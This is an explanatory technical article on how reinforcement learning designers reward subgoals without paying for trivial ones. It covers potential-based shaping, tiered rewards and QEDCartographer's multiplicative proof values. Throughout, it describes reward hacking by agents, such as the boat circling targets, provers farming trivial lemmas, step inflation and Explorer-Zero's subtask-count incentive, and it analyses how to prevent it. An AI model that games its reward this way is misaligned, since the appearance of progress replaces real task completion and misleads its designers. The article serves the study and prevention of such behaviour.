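# Rewarding subgoals without paying for trivial ones: how it is done and where it fails

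## How an agent can earn reward from subgoals nobody needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as when a proof is complete or a robot reaches a door. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for subgoals, intermediate tasks whose completion should help with the main one. But an agent rewarded for every subgoal may collect more by completing easy, useless ones than by finishing the task. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked out several rules for setting subgoal rewards to prevent this. The problem is harder when the agent can also invent its own subgoals.

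### Rewards, returns and values

At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which may be random, giving each available action a probability.

Theorem proving is a convenient example. In a proof assistant such as Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, the state is the set of statements the user still has to prove, called *obligations*. An action is a command that either proves the current obligation or replaces it with one or more new ones (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024, *QEDCartographer*). The proof is complete when no obligations remain, and the natural reward is 1 at that moment and 0 before it.

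The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten steps of delay shrink a reward to about a third. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

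A *value function* V gives the return that the agent can expect from each state. The value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, a relation known as the Bellman equation. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, in an environment without chance, it reads

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ V(s′) },

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. Through this equation a payment at one step can raise the value of every earlier state from which the agent can reach it, whether or not the paid step was of any use.

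### Why designers pay for subgoals

An agent that has not yet received a reward has nothing to learn from, so it acts more or less at random until it succeeds by chance. If that success took a long sequence of actions, the reward does not show which of them mattered. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives these problems as the main reason for replacing rare rewards with more frequent ones.

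*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often a language-model agent learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards. In its training method, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is judged relative to the rest of its group. If all attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With a success probability of p and a group of G attempts, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would learn nothing from about 92 percent of its groups of eight. Rewarding completed subtasks distinguishes attempts that got halfway from those that made no progress. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications that an agent operates through code, 22 percent of attempts earned no reward at the end of training with subtask rewards, compared with 39 percent without them. The share of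 test tasks completed rose from 45.8 to 59.7 percent, but the training tasks also changed, so the subtask rewards can't account for the whole gain.

The standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises against rewarding subgoals. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even if it loses the game as a result. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about how to win into the agent's initial policy or initial value function, and reserve the reward for winning.

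The chess program would be a case of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It distinguishes flaws in the reward from loopholes in the environment, such as a simulator bug, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Subgoal farming, in which an agent raises its reward by creating or repeating subgoals that do not advance the main task, mostly comes from flaws in the reward. The agent breaks no rule of the game, and the usual remedy is to change what earns reward.

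### Repeating subgoals and inventing them

The best-known early case is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on the computer game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate how rewards along the way can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the agent is rewarded for the change in a score assigned to each state.

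The game's designers had fixed the list of targets, and the agent exploited it by hitting the same ones repeatedly. A simple fix is to reward each target only once. The state must then include a record of which targets have been hit, because the reward depends on it. The agent may still go out of its way to hit each target once, but its total reward from targets is capped, and circling in the lagoon earns nothing after the first lap.

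Rewarding each subgoal only once does not solve the problem when the agent can create new subgoals. Devidze repeats a textbook example of a robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect, each piece of which counts as new. A theorem prover can do something similar. It needs to be able to introduce lemmas, which are extra statements that it proves partway through a proof and then uses. But if it earns reward for each proof obligation it closes, it can also introduce 0 = 0, then 1 = 1, then 2 = 2. Each of these is a trivial subgoal, meaning that it takes almost no work to complete and does not make the theorem any easier to prove. No two are the same, so a rule against rewarding the same subgoal twice never applies. Language models that earn reward for each step of their reasoning can similarly split a solution into needlessly many steps, which is called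 step inflation.

*Explorer-Zero* describes a current system that rewards subtasks whether or not they help. One model, the proposer, explores an environment, makes up a task, carries it out and declares subtasks as it completes them. A second model, the solver, then trains on the task. Part of the proposer's reward is a fixed positive weight times the number of subtasks it has declared. The count excludes only near-duplicates, which are subtasks that change the environment in exactly the same way and whose descriptions share more than 60 percent of their words.

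Over training, the average number of declared subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. That increase alone could equally reflect better planning or farming reward with unnecessary subtasks. Liu and colleagues recognized that the proposer might insert irrelevant steps, so they traced which of its interactions on AppWorld contributed to the final task. A larger share contributed than in a variant without subtasks, and the runs were about equally long, so the proposer does not seem to have farmed. The reward formula still creates an incentive to do so, however, and farming might emerge with longer training or a more capable proposer.

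### What a detour earns

A small calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a reward received at the end of step n is multiplied by γ^n, with γ = 0.9. (The textbook formula uses γ^(n−1), but the extra factor of γ scales every return equally, so it changes no comparison.) If a theorem takes three steps to prove and gives a reward of 1, proving it directly gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

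Now suppose the prover receives a reward of 1 for every obligation it closes, including those it introduced itself. It can create a trivial obligation in step 1 and close it in step 2, which earns 0.9² = 0.81. It then proves the theorem in three more steps, finishing at the end of step 5 and earning another 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The total is 1.400, almost twice the return of the proof without the detour. Adding another such detour raises the total further.

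| Plan | Steps that end in a reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the theorem directly | 3 | 0.729 |
| One detour, then the proof | 2, 5 | 1.400 |
| Two detours, then the proof | 2, 4, 7 | 1.944 |
| Ten detours, then the proof | 2, 4, … 20, 23 | 3.833 |
| Detours for ever | 2, 4, 6, … | 4.263 |

The last row is the sum 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + …, which equals 0.81/0.19. It is the largest return in the table, even though the agent never proves the theorem. In the row with ten detours, the finished proof contributes less than 0.09 of the total.

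An obvious response is to pay less for side obligations. Let the payment be r, and let V be the return from finishing without a detour. The detour earns γ²r and delays everything else by two steps, so the prover gets γ²r + γ²V in place of V. It gains whenever

r > V(1 − γ²)/γ².

For the three-step theorem the limit is 0.171, so a subgoal reward of 0.1 would be safe. But the limit shrinks with V. For a theorem that takes thirty steps, V is 0.042 and the limit is about 0.01, so a reward of 0.1 makes farming attractive again. A prover that succeeds only half the time has half the expected return and so half the limit. Any fixed reward that is safe for easy theorems and strong provers will be too large for some hard theorem or weak prover, and those are the cases where a designer would want subgoal rewards to help.

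### The no-gain condition

The example doesn't guarantee that adding a needless subgoal never raises the agent's return. A subgoal is needless if completing it leaves the rest of the task exactly as hard as before. A course of action with needless subgoals, however many, must not earn a higher return than the same course of action without them.

We call a reward rule incentive-compatible if it meets this condition. The term comes from economics, where it usually describes arrangements under which people do best by acting honestly. The sense here is much narrower, and an agent under such a rule can still pick poor subgoals, miss good ones or fail at the task altogether.

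The weaker guarantee is that a detour never raises the return, and the stronger one is that it always lowers it. If only the finished theorem earns reward and γ is 0.9, a detour cuts the return from 0.729 to 0.590, which meets the stronger guarantee. With γ = 1 the return is 1 either way, so the prover neither gains nor loses by padding its proof with a thousand trivial obligations. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* contains an exercise in which a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze, without discounting, and shows no improvement with training, because a slow escape earns as much as a quick one. The difference matters in practice because learned values contain errors. If a detour leaves the return unchanged, a small error in its favour is enough to make an agent take it, whereas if it lowers the return, the agent can tolerate some error.

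A well-known theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) may seem to rule out any such guarantee. The paper compares a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may involve chance, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

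Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner's reward is 1 for each room cleaned, while the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking. It can reverse the ranking if the robot cleans some rooms only part of the time. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, averages 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 for the owner.

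If an agent can pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them is constant. The proof mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixing odds match its return under the proxy, and some match its return under the true reward. If those odds differed, a mixture with odds halfway between them would beat the third policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, so the pair would be hackable. The odds must therefore always agree, which means the rankings are identical. The short statement of the theorem leaves out the exception that pairs with the same ranking are unhackable, even when neither reward is constant. Potential-based payments aim at this kind of agreement, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward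 Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of subgoal rewards to payments that were not potential-based.

The no-gain condition is also far less demanding than unhackability. It concerns only pairs of policies that differ by a needless subgoal, while the theorem covers every pair of policies. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for a finished proof, and the reward is discounted by the proof's length. Each detour in the example multiplies the return by 0.81, so the agent never gains by adding trivial subgoals. But the reward is still hackable if the designer also cares whether people can read the proof, because it ranks a short, obscure proof above a longer, clear one. Rules that multiply subgoal values between zero and one are likewise meant only to keep agents from gaining by adding trivial subgoals.

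Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They also prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions in which neither function is constant and the two rank the policies differently. They note that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

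## Paying for change in a measure of progress

Potential-based shaping pays for changes in a score, the *potential* Φ(s), which the designer gives each state s as an estimate of how far the agent has got. Each step from s to s′ then earns the task reward plus a *shaping reward*

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step that raises the potential earns extra reward, and a step that lowers it again loses about as much. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies are best, whatever Φ the designer picks, a property called *policy invariance*.

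### Why the payments cancel

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the reward had been the change in a potential, such as minus the distance to the goal, the penalty for riding away during half of each circle would have roughly cancelled the reward for the other half.

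The general proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. With the first step's reward counted in full, as in the textbook formula, the shaping rewards over T steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches 0 as T grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence that value, because the starting state is fixed before it acts.

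The same result follows from the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the shaped value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state is lowered by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The identity also holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is equally close to optimal in the original one.

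*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that loops can earn shaping reward. A loop of k steps from s back to s earns γ^k Φ(s) − Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative and γ is below 1. Let V be the task return that the agent would get from s without looping. The shaped return is V − Φ(s) without the loop and γ^k V − Φ(s) with it, so looping still lowers the return by (1 − γ^k)V, the same amount as with no shaping.

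### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A small construction shows why. Let −Φ(s) be the shaping total for going from s straight to an end state and staying there. If F is not potential-based, then for some s and s′ the route that goes through s′ earns a different shaping total from the direct route, say d more. Now take an environment in which these are the only two routes, and in which the direct route has the higher task return by d/2. The direct route is best, but the shaped reward puts the detour ahead by d/2. (If the route through s′ earns less, the same construction works with the routes swapped.)

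A bonus of 1 for every closed obligation fails in the same way, because an agent can take a detour to close a trivial one. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward code with one-time milestone bonuses, and note that these bonuses can also change which behaviour is best.

The converse concerns payments that are harmless in every environment. In a particular environment, other payments can be harmless too, as the 0.1 bonus for side obligations was for the three-step theorem. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that harmless payments outside the potential-based form exist in any non-trivial environment. Finding them requires knowledge of the environment that the designer may not have.

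### Subgoals that the agent creates

Ng and colleagues built one of their test potentials from subgoals. Their agent had to pick up four flags in a grid in a set order and then reach a goal. They estimated the value of a state as −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is the number of steps needed to go directly to the goal. The formula counts down from five, so it needs a fixed list of subgoals. An agent that makes up its own subgoals has no fixed total, so the designer has to count something else.

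One choice of Φ is minus the number of open subgoals. A prover that starts with one theorem to prove has Φ = −1. If it creates a trivial subgoal, Φ falls to −2 and the reward for that step is 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. Closing the subgoal brings Φ back to −1 and gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. With the second reward discounted by one step, the detour's total reward is −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19.

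The prover gains no more from the trivial obligation than it would from waiting. A step that changes nothing earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, so two idle steps also earn 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Both choices delay the proof by two steps.

The other obvious choice for Φ is the number of side obligations completed so far. The table shows both potentials through one detour and the three-step proof. Each potential is set to zero when the proof is complete.

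| Step | Action | Payment if Φ = −(open) | Payment if Φ = completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a trivial obligation | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Close it | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Work on the theorem | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Work on the theorem | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | Finish the proof | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| | Discounted total | 1.0 | 0 |

A direct proof earns the same totals as a detour, 1.0 and 0. Only the task reward differs, at 0.9² = 0.81 after a direct proof and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 after a detour.

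Shaping therefore protects against the detour only as much as the task reward already does. The detour lowers the return by (1 − γ²)V, where V is the return from proving the theorem directly, so there is still no loss when γ = 1. The loss is also close to zero for a prover that has almost never succeeded, because it expects almost no return from the theorem. Shaping gives such a prover no reason to start or stop farming trivial subgoals.

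The order of rewards and penalties also depends on the measure. If it counts open subgoals, the prover loses reward when it opens a subgoal and regains it one step later. If it counts completed subgoals, the prover gains reward first and loses it at the end, perhaps hundreds of steps later. A learner that has not yet connected this loss to its cause may keep completing trivial subgoals for a while, even though the best policy doesn't.

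### What the agent keeps when the episode ends

The cancellation depends on the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which vanishes in an endless task. But a proof attempt ends after a finite number of steps, and the agent's choices affect the final state. The standard fix is for the designer to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in and however the episode ends. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits this fix to Marek Grześ (2017).

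Suppose the designer forgets this and uses the number of completed side obligations as the potential. After one detour, the shaping reward on the last step is −0.1 instead of −1, and the prover keeps 0.9⁵ = 0.590 in discounted shaping reward. Its return is 0.656 + 0.590 = 1.247, against 0.81 for the direct proof. The best plan is to make four detours before finishing, for a return of 1.604.

The error gets worse as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, a prover can close 50 trivial obligations, run out of time and keep 50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 18.30. If it also proves the theorem, it has time for at most 48 detours and gets 18.12. A direct proof gets only 0.98, so the best policy is never to prove the theorem.

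Counting open subgoals causes less trouble here, because a finished proof has none and Φ is already zero. At a time limit, the problem returns with the opposite sign. A prover that runs out of time with n obligations open loses γ^T n, which could make it less likely to split a hard theorem into cases near the limit. The designer therefore has to set the potential to zero at timeouts as well.

Setting the final potential to zero can make the reward for success negative. A prover with five completed lemmas receives 1 − 5 = −4 for the step that finishes the proof, while an idle step gives −0.5. Finishing is still better, since idling forever gives −5 in total, but the learner has to look far ahead to see this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids the problem by capping a learned potential at 0.9 where the goal reward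 is 1.

### Potentials that change or depend on the past

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, for example by learning it from the agent's experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that policy invariance survives if the shaping reward uses the version of the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s).

Version t + 1 then gives the potential of s′ both when the agent arrives and when it leaves, so the terms cancel as before. The total is −Φ₀(s₀) plus a last term, which must be handled in the same way at the end of an episode.

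If the versions of the potential don't match, the cancellation fails. Suppose the agent receives γ × 2 for arriving in a state, and an update then lowers that state's potential to 1 before the agent leaves. The penalty for leaving then cancels only half of the reward for arriving. An agent whose behaviour influences the updates could learn to cause such drops.

Bahrpeyma describes a practical version of this mistake. Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. If the software recomputes only the arrival term of a stored step with the latest potential, the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both terms preserves the guarantee for that potential, but each new version of the potential gives the learner a new set of rewards to fit, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner adapts to these changes.

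Another difficulty arises when provers set their own subgoals, because two provers with the same open obligations may have proved different numbers of lemmas. As with the boat's targets, the designer can add a record of completed subgoals to the state so that the original theorem applies.

Forbes and colleagues (2024) give a condition that works directly with histories. For an episode of N steps, the expected value of γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the agent's action at step t. If the final potential is zero, any score computed from the record up to that moment satisfies the condition, including one based on a growing list of subgoals. A score based on whether a lemma later proves useful generally does not, because it depends on later actions. Potentials that depend on the current action also need care. As Forbes and colleagues recount, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way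 to convert any reward into such a potential, and Behboudian and colleagues (2022) proved that the conversion can change the best policy.

Some scores also carry over from one episode to the next. Bahrpeyma reports that Lidayan and colleagues (2025) proved that if a potential of this kind is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's task return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. Because the potential is bounded, its increases must eventually become too small to matter. A count of the different lemmas a prover has ever proved also only rises, but it has no bound because trivial lemmas never run out, so the result does not cover it.

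### Shaping as a choice of first guesses

If shaping doesn't change which policies are best, its benefit must come from its effect on how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes this effect for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and updates one entry after every step.

Learners A and B go through the same experiences. A receives shaping rewards and starts with the table Q₀(s, a), while B receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Each learner corrects its table in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to A's error, and the Φ in B's starting values adds the same amount to B's error. Their corrections are therefore equal, and the tables always differ by exactly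 Φ(s).

That difference is the same for every action in a state. Most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so both learners behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that, for a learner with a table, the designer may as well skip the shaping rewards and write the potential into the starting values, which is close to what Sutton and Barto advise. But Bahrpeyma warns against assuming this equivalence for neural networks, and Devlin and Kudenko proved that a potential that changes during learning can't be reduced to a set of starting values.

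The ideal first guess for Φ is the true value of each state, V. With Φ = V, the best shaped return from every state is zero, and the agent only has to avoid steps that appear to lose value. A bad guess can slow learning and waste exploration, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), but it doesn't change the best policy.

Even limited damage can be large in practice. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the time it takes to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If the values are optimistic and the environment involves no chance, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries another action whenever one turns out worse than expected.

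The negative of the number of open subgoals is a poor potential by this standard when the learner's estimates start at zero. Using it amounts to starting with an initial estimate of −1 for a theorem that is worth 0.81. The agent receives 0.1 for every idle step, so the first action it tries looks good and it has little reason to try others.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes correcting this by adding a constant to the potential. In the theorem example, adding 1.5 everywhere except at the end changes Φ from −1 to 0.5 when one obligation is open. An idle step now earns −0.05. Creating and closing a trivial obligation earns −0.95 + 0.9 × 0.95 = −0.095, which still equals the total for two idle steps but is now negative. The finishing step still earns a positive reward, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The best policy is unchanged, but the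 immediate rewards now discourage the detour.

The paper also identifies a limitation of potentials that change gradually. A step that raises Φ by δ adds γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s) to the reward, which is negative if δ is small enough. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.5, any increase smaller than about 0.005 is penalised. A robot arm that moves a millimetre at a time could lose reward for every step in the right direction.

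### Exploration bonuses as loans

Designers often reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, which helps it find rare rewards but can distract it from the task. In 2024 Forbes and colleagues turned such bonuses into potential-based rewards with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. A normalised version also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that late states don't look bad merely because the final deduction falls there.

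The test environment was DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the setting where the bonus most often changed the best policy, the normalised method settled after 1.26 million training steps and then averaged 51 steps per episode. The plain bonus took 6.07 million training steps and then averaged 62 per episode. Without a bonus, or without the normalisation, the agent did not learn the task. When the bonus was smaller and the discount factor lower, the agent learned fastest with the plain bonus, taking 1.46 million steps against 1.67 million.

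The results did not carry over to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are extremely rare. Forbes and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained with PBIM never scored in it. PBIM cancels its bonuses with a penalty at the end of the episode, and cancelling a bonus from t steps earlier requires a penalty 1/γ^t times as large. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty for the first bonus is about 23,000 times the bonus itself, which swamps everything else the agent has learned.

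A potential that counts completed subgoals doesn't have this problem, because it deducts a little reward along the way. These deductions are the −0.1 in steps 3 and 4 of the table. The deduction left for the end is then just the number of completed subgoals.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method so that each bonus can be subtracted at any later time, and proves that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the best policies has this form. Shorter delays helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but even with the best delay, a single step, the agent scored significantly less than with the plain bonus. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training also preserved the best policy in theory, but scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

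Forbes and colleagues then dropped the potential-based form. Their new method, ADOPS, estimates the return from the task and the return from bonuses separately. It lowers a bonus only where the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look at least as good as the current policy, and raises it where it would make a better action look worse. One variant, which phases in the correction during training, beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs each. The guarantee for ADOPS is weaker because it assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that a small change would improve, whereas the potential-based proof holds however badly the agent estimates values.

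### Ranking states in tiers

Shaping takes the task reward as given. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, instead build the task reward itself from a ranking of states. The designer sorts states into k tiers, from worst to best, and gives all states in tier i the same reward r_i, subject to

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0.

Receiving r at every step forever gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so the constraint makes a single step in one tier worse than staying in the next tier up forever. With γ = 0.9, the rewards could be 0 for the goal and −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1 for the tiers below it. The agent should therefore move up the tiers as fast as it can and avoid dropping back.

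For three tiers, in which both goals and obstacles end the task, Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is *Pareto-optimal*. This means that no other policy does at least as well at every point in time, both in its probability of having reached the goal and in its probability of having avoided obstacles, and strictly better on one of them at some point. Ordering the rewards correctly does not guarantee this. In a standard grid with lava, they drew 1,000 random sets of rewards with lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5 percent led to a policy that another one beat in this sense.

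On the flag task of Ng and colleagues, agents learned fastest with Tiered Reward, which used one tier for each number of flags collected and a last one for the goal. When all estimates started at zero, adding shaping with the same tier values as a potential to a penalty of 1 per step made learning orders of magnitude slower than the penalty alone. The potentials were negative, so staying in the same tier earned a positive shaping reward, as idle steps do for the prover. Shaping did much better with very optimistic starting estimates, but Tiered Reward was still faster. However, Tiered Reward's rewards grow so far apart that the upper tiers become almost indistinguishable after rescaling for a neural network. In one maze, using more than five tiers made learning steadily worse.

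Tiers suit a fixed list of subgoals much better than a list that the agent can extend. If the tier is the number of subgoals completed, the agent can raise it fastest by adding and completing trivial ones. If the tier is higher when fewer subgoals are open, the agent has reason to avoid opening useful subgoals as well as trivial ones. Under the rewards above, the prover receives −0.1 per step while one obligation is open and −1.1 while two are. Leaving the theorem unproved forever gives a return of −1. Splitting it into two cases on the first step gives a lower return, at most −0.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −1.09, even if the prover then finishes immediately.

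## Multiplying subgoal values kept between zero and one

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for subgoals and later subtracts that reward. QEDCartographer, a prover for Coq that Sanchez-Stern and colleagues presented in August 2024, gives every open obligation a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies these values to get the value of the whole proof state. It gives no reward for subgoals. An extra obligation adds a factor of at most 1, so it can't raise the product.

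### Rewards set by hand

This rule was meant to replace reward schemes like the one in the earlier *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent to prove theorems in HOL4, another proof assistant. Commands in proof assistants are called *tactics*. The agent received 0.1 when a tactic produced new subgoals, 0.2 when it closed one, and −0.1 for any other step. It received 5 for a finished proof, or 15 if the theorem had a low success rate so far. If it used all 50 permitted steps without a proof, it received −5.

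An example from Wu and colleagues shows how these rewards favour needless work. A single tactic can prove the statement "if p, then q implies p", which earns 0.2. The agent can also split the statement into two cases, p true and p false, and prove each separately. That takes three steps and earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. With their discount factor of 0.99, the two extra steps reduce the value of later rewards by about 2 percent. If the final reward is 5, the delay lowers its value by about 0.1, so the agent still gains about 0.2 overall. If the final reward is 15, the loss from the delay nearly equals the gain from the extra steps.

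According to Wu and colleagues, the penalty for failure was included because it "reduces the tendency" to make irrelevant progress, but it does not remove the incentive. An agent that found a new subgoal at each of its 50 steps would collect 3.95 after discounting, and the penalty at the end would subtract only about 3.06.

Two features of the system made it harder for the agent to collect rewards for trivial subgoals. Repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changed nothing, and the agent lost 0.1 in reward each time that happened. The agent also had only nine tactics, whose arguments were existing theorems or variables from the goal, so it could not state new lemmas. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, while several established automatic provers combined proved 112. Wu and colleagues did not vary the rewards in their tests, so the results don't show whether the agent farmed subgoals.

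Sanchez-Stern and colleagues object to the hand-made rewards and to the short list of tactics, which restricts what the prover can prove. They give two examples of how intermediate rewards in Coq could go wrong. If an agent earns reward for making obligations simpler, it might learn to run only `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the current obligation with False. No statement is simpler than False, but the agent can prove False only if the assumptions contradict each other. If an agent instead loses reward for tactics that produce errors, it might keep running `simpl`, a simplification tactic that never fails, even when there is nothing left to simplify.

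### How the values combine

Each tactic works on one obligation in the proof state. Let f(s, a) be the set of obligations that tactic a leaves in place of obligation s. The set may contain one obligation, several or none. QEDCartographer replaces the Bellman equation with

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ ∏ V(s′) },

where ∏ stands for the product over all s′ in f(s, a). The ordinary Bellman equation has the value of a single next state in that place.

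In a worked example from Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, induction splits the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n into a base case and a recursive case. The base case needs one more step and the recursive case needs five. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and their combined value is the product, 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531.

A tactic that closes an obligation leaves an empty set. The product of no numbers is 1, just as the sum of no numbers is 0, so an obligation that one tactic can close is worth γ × 1 = γ even when R is zero. A reward of 1 that arrived one step later would be worth exactly as much. The empty product thus does the work of a reward for closing obligations, and the final form of the equation has no R at all:

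V(s) = max over a of { γ ∏ V(s′) }.

The value of a proof state still rises when the prover makes progress. When the prover closes the base case of the induction, the factor 0.9 disappears and the value rises from 0.531 to 0.59. Opening an obligation lowers the value because it adds a factor.

The two pathological tactics also become less attractive. If False cannot be proved from the current assumptions, its value is 0, and so is the value of any plan that begins with `exfalso`. If `simpl` changes nothing, the remaining obligation is still s, so running `simpl` is worth γV(s), which is less than V(s) for any obligation the prover can prove.

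### Why a trivial obligation cannot pay

Suppose a tactic leaves obligations whose values multiply to P, and a variant leaves the same obligations plus a trivial one, t. The original tactic is worth γ × P, and the variant is worth γ × P × V(t). Since P is not negative and V(t) is at most 1, the variant is never worth more than the original. Adding more trivial obligations can't raise the value either, because each one multiplies it by another factor of at most 1.

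When the prover spends a separate step on creating the trivial obligation, it also pays an extra factor of γ. An obligation worth V then becomes γ × V(t) × V. In the example of the three-step theorem, V is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the trivial obligation takes one step to close, so V(t) = 0.9. The detour lowers the value to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

Ten detours lower it to 0.089, and a prover that makes detours forever gets 0. When each closed obligation earned a reward of 1, that prover had the highest return.

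This meets the stronger of the two guarantees, because a detour always lowers the value of a provable theorem. The reduction is 19 percent with γ = 0.9 and 2 percent with γ = 0.99 for every theorem, however many steps its proof takes.

Adding the values would not give this protection. If the prover used γ times the sum of the values, the theorem and the trivial obligation together would be worth 0.9 × (0.729 + 0.9) = 1.466, about twice the value of the theorem alone. A tactic would score higher the more obligations it left. The empty sum is 0, so the designer would also have to add back an explicit reward for closing an obligation.

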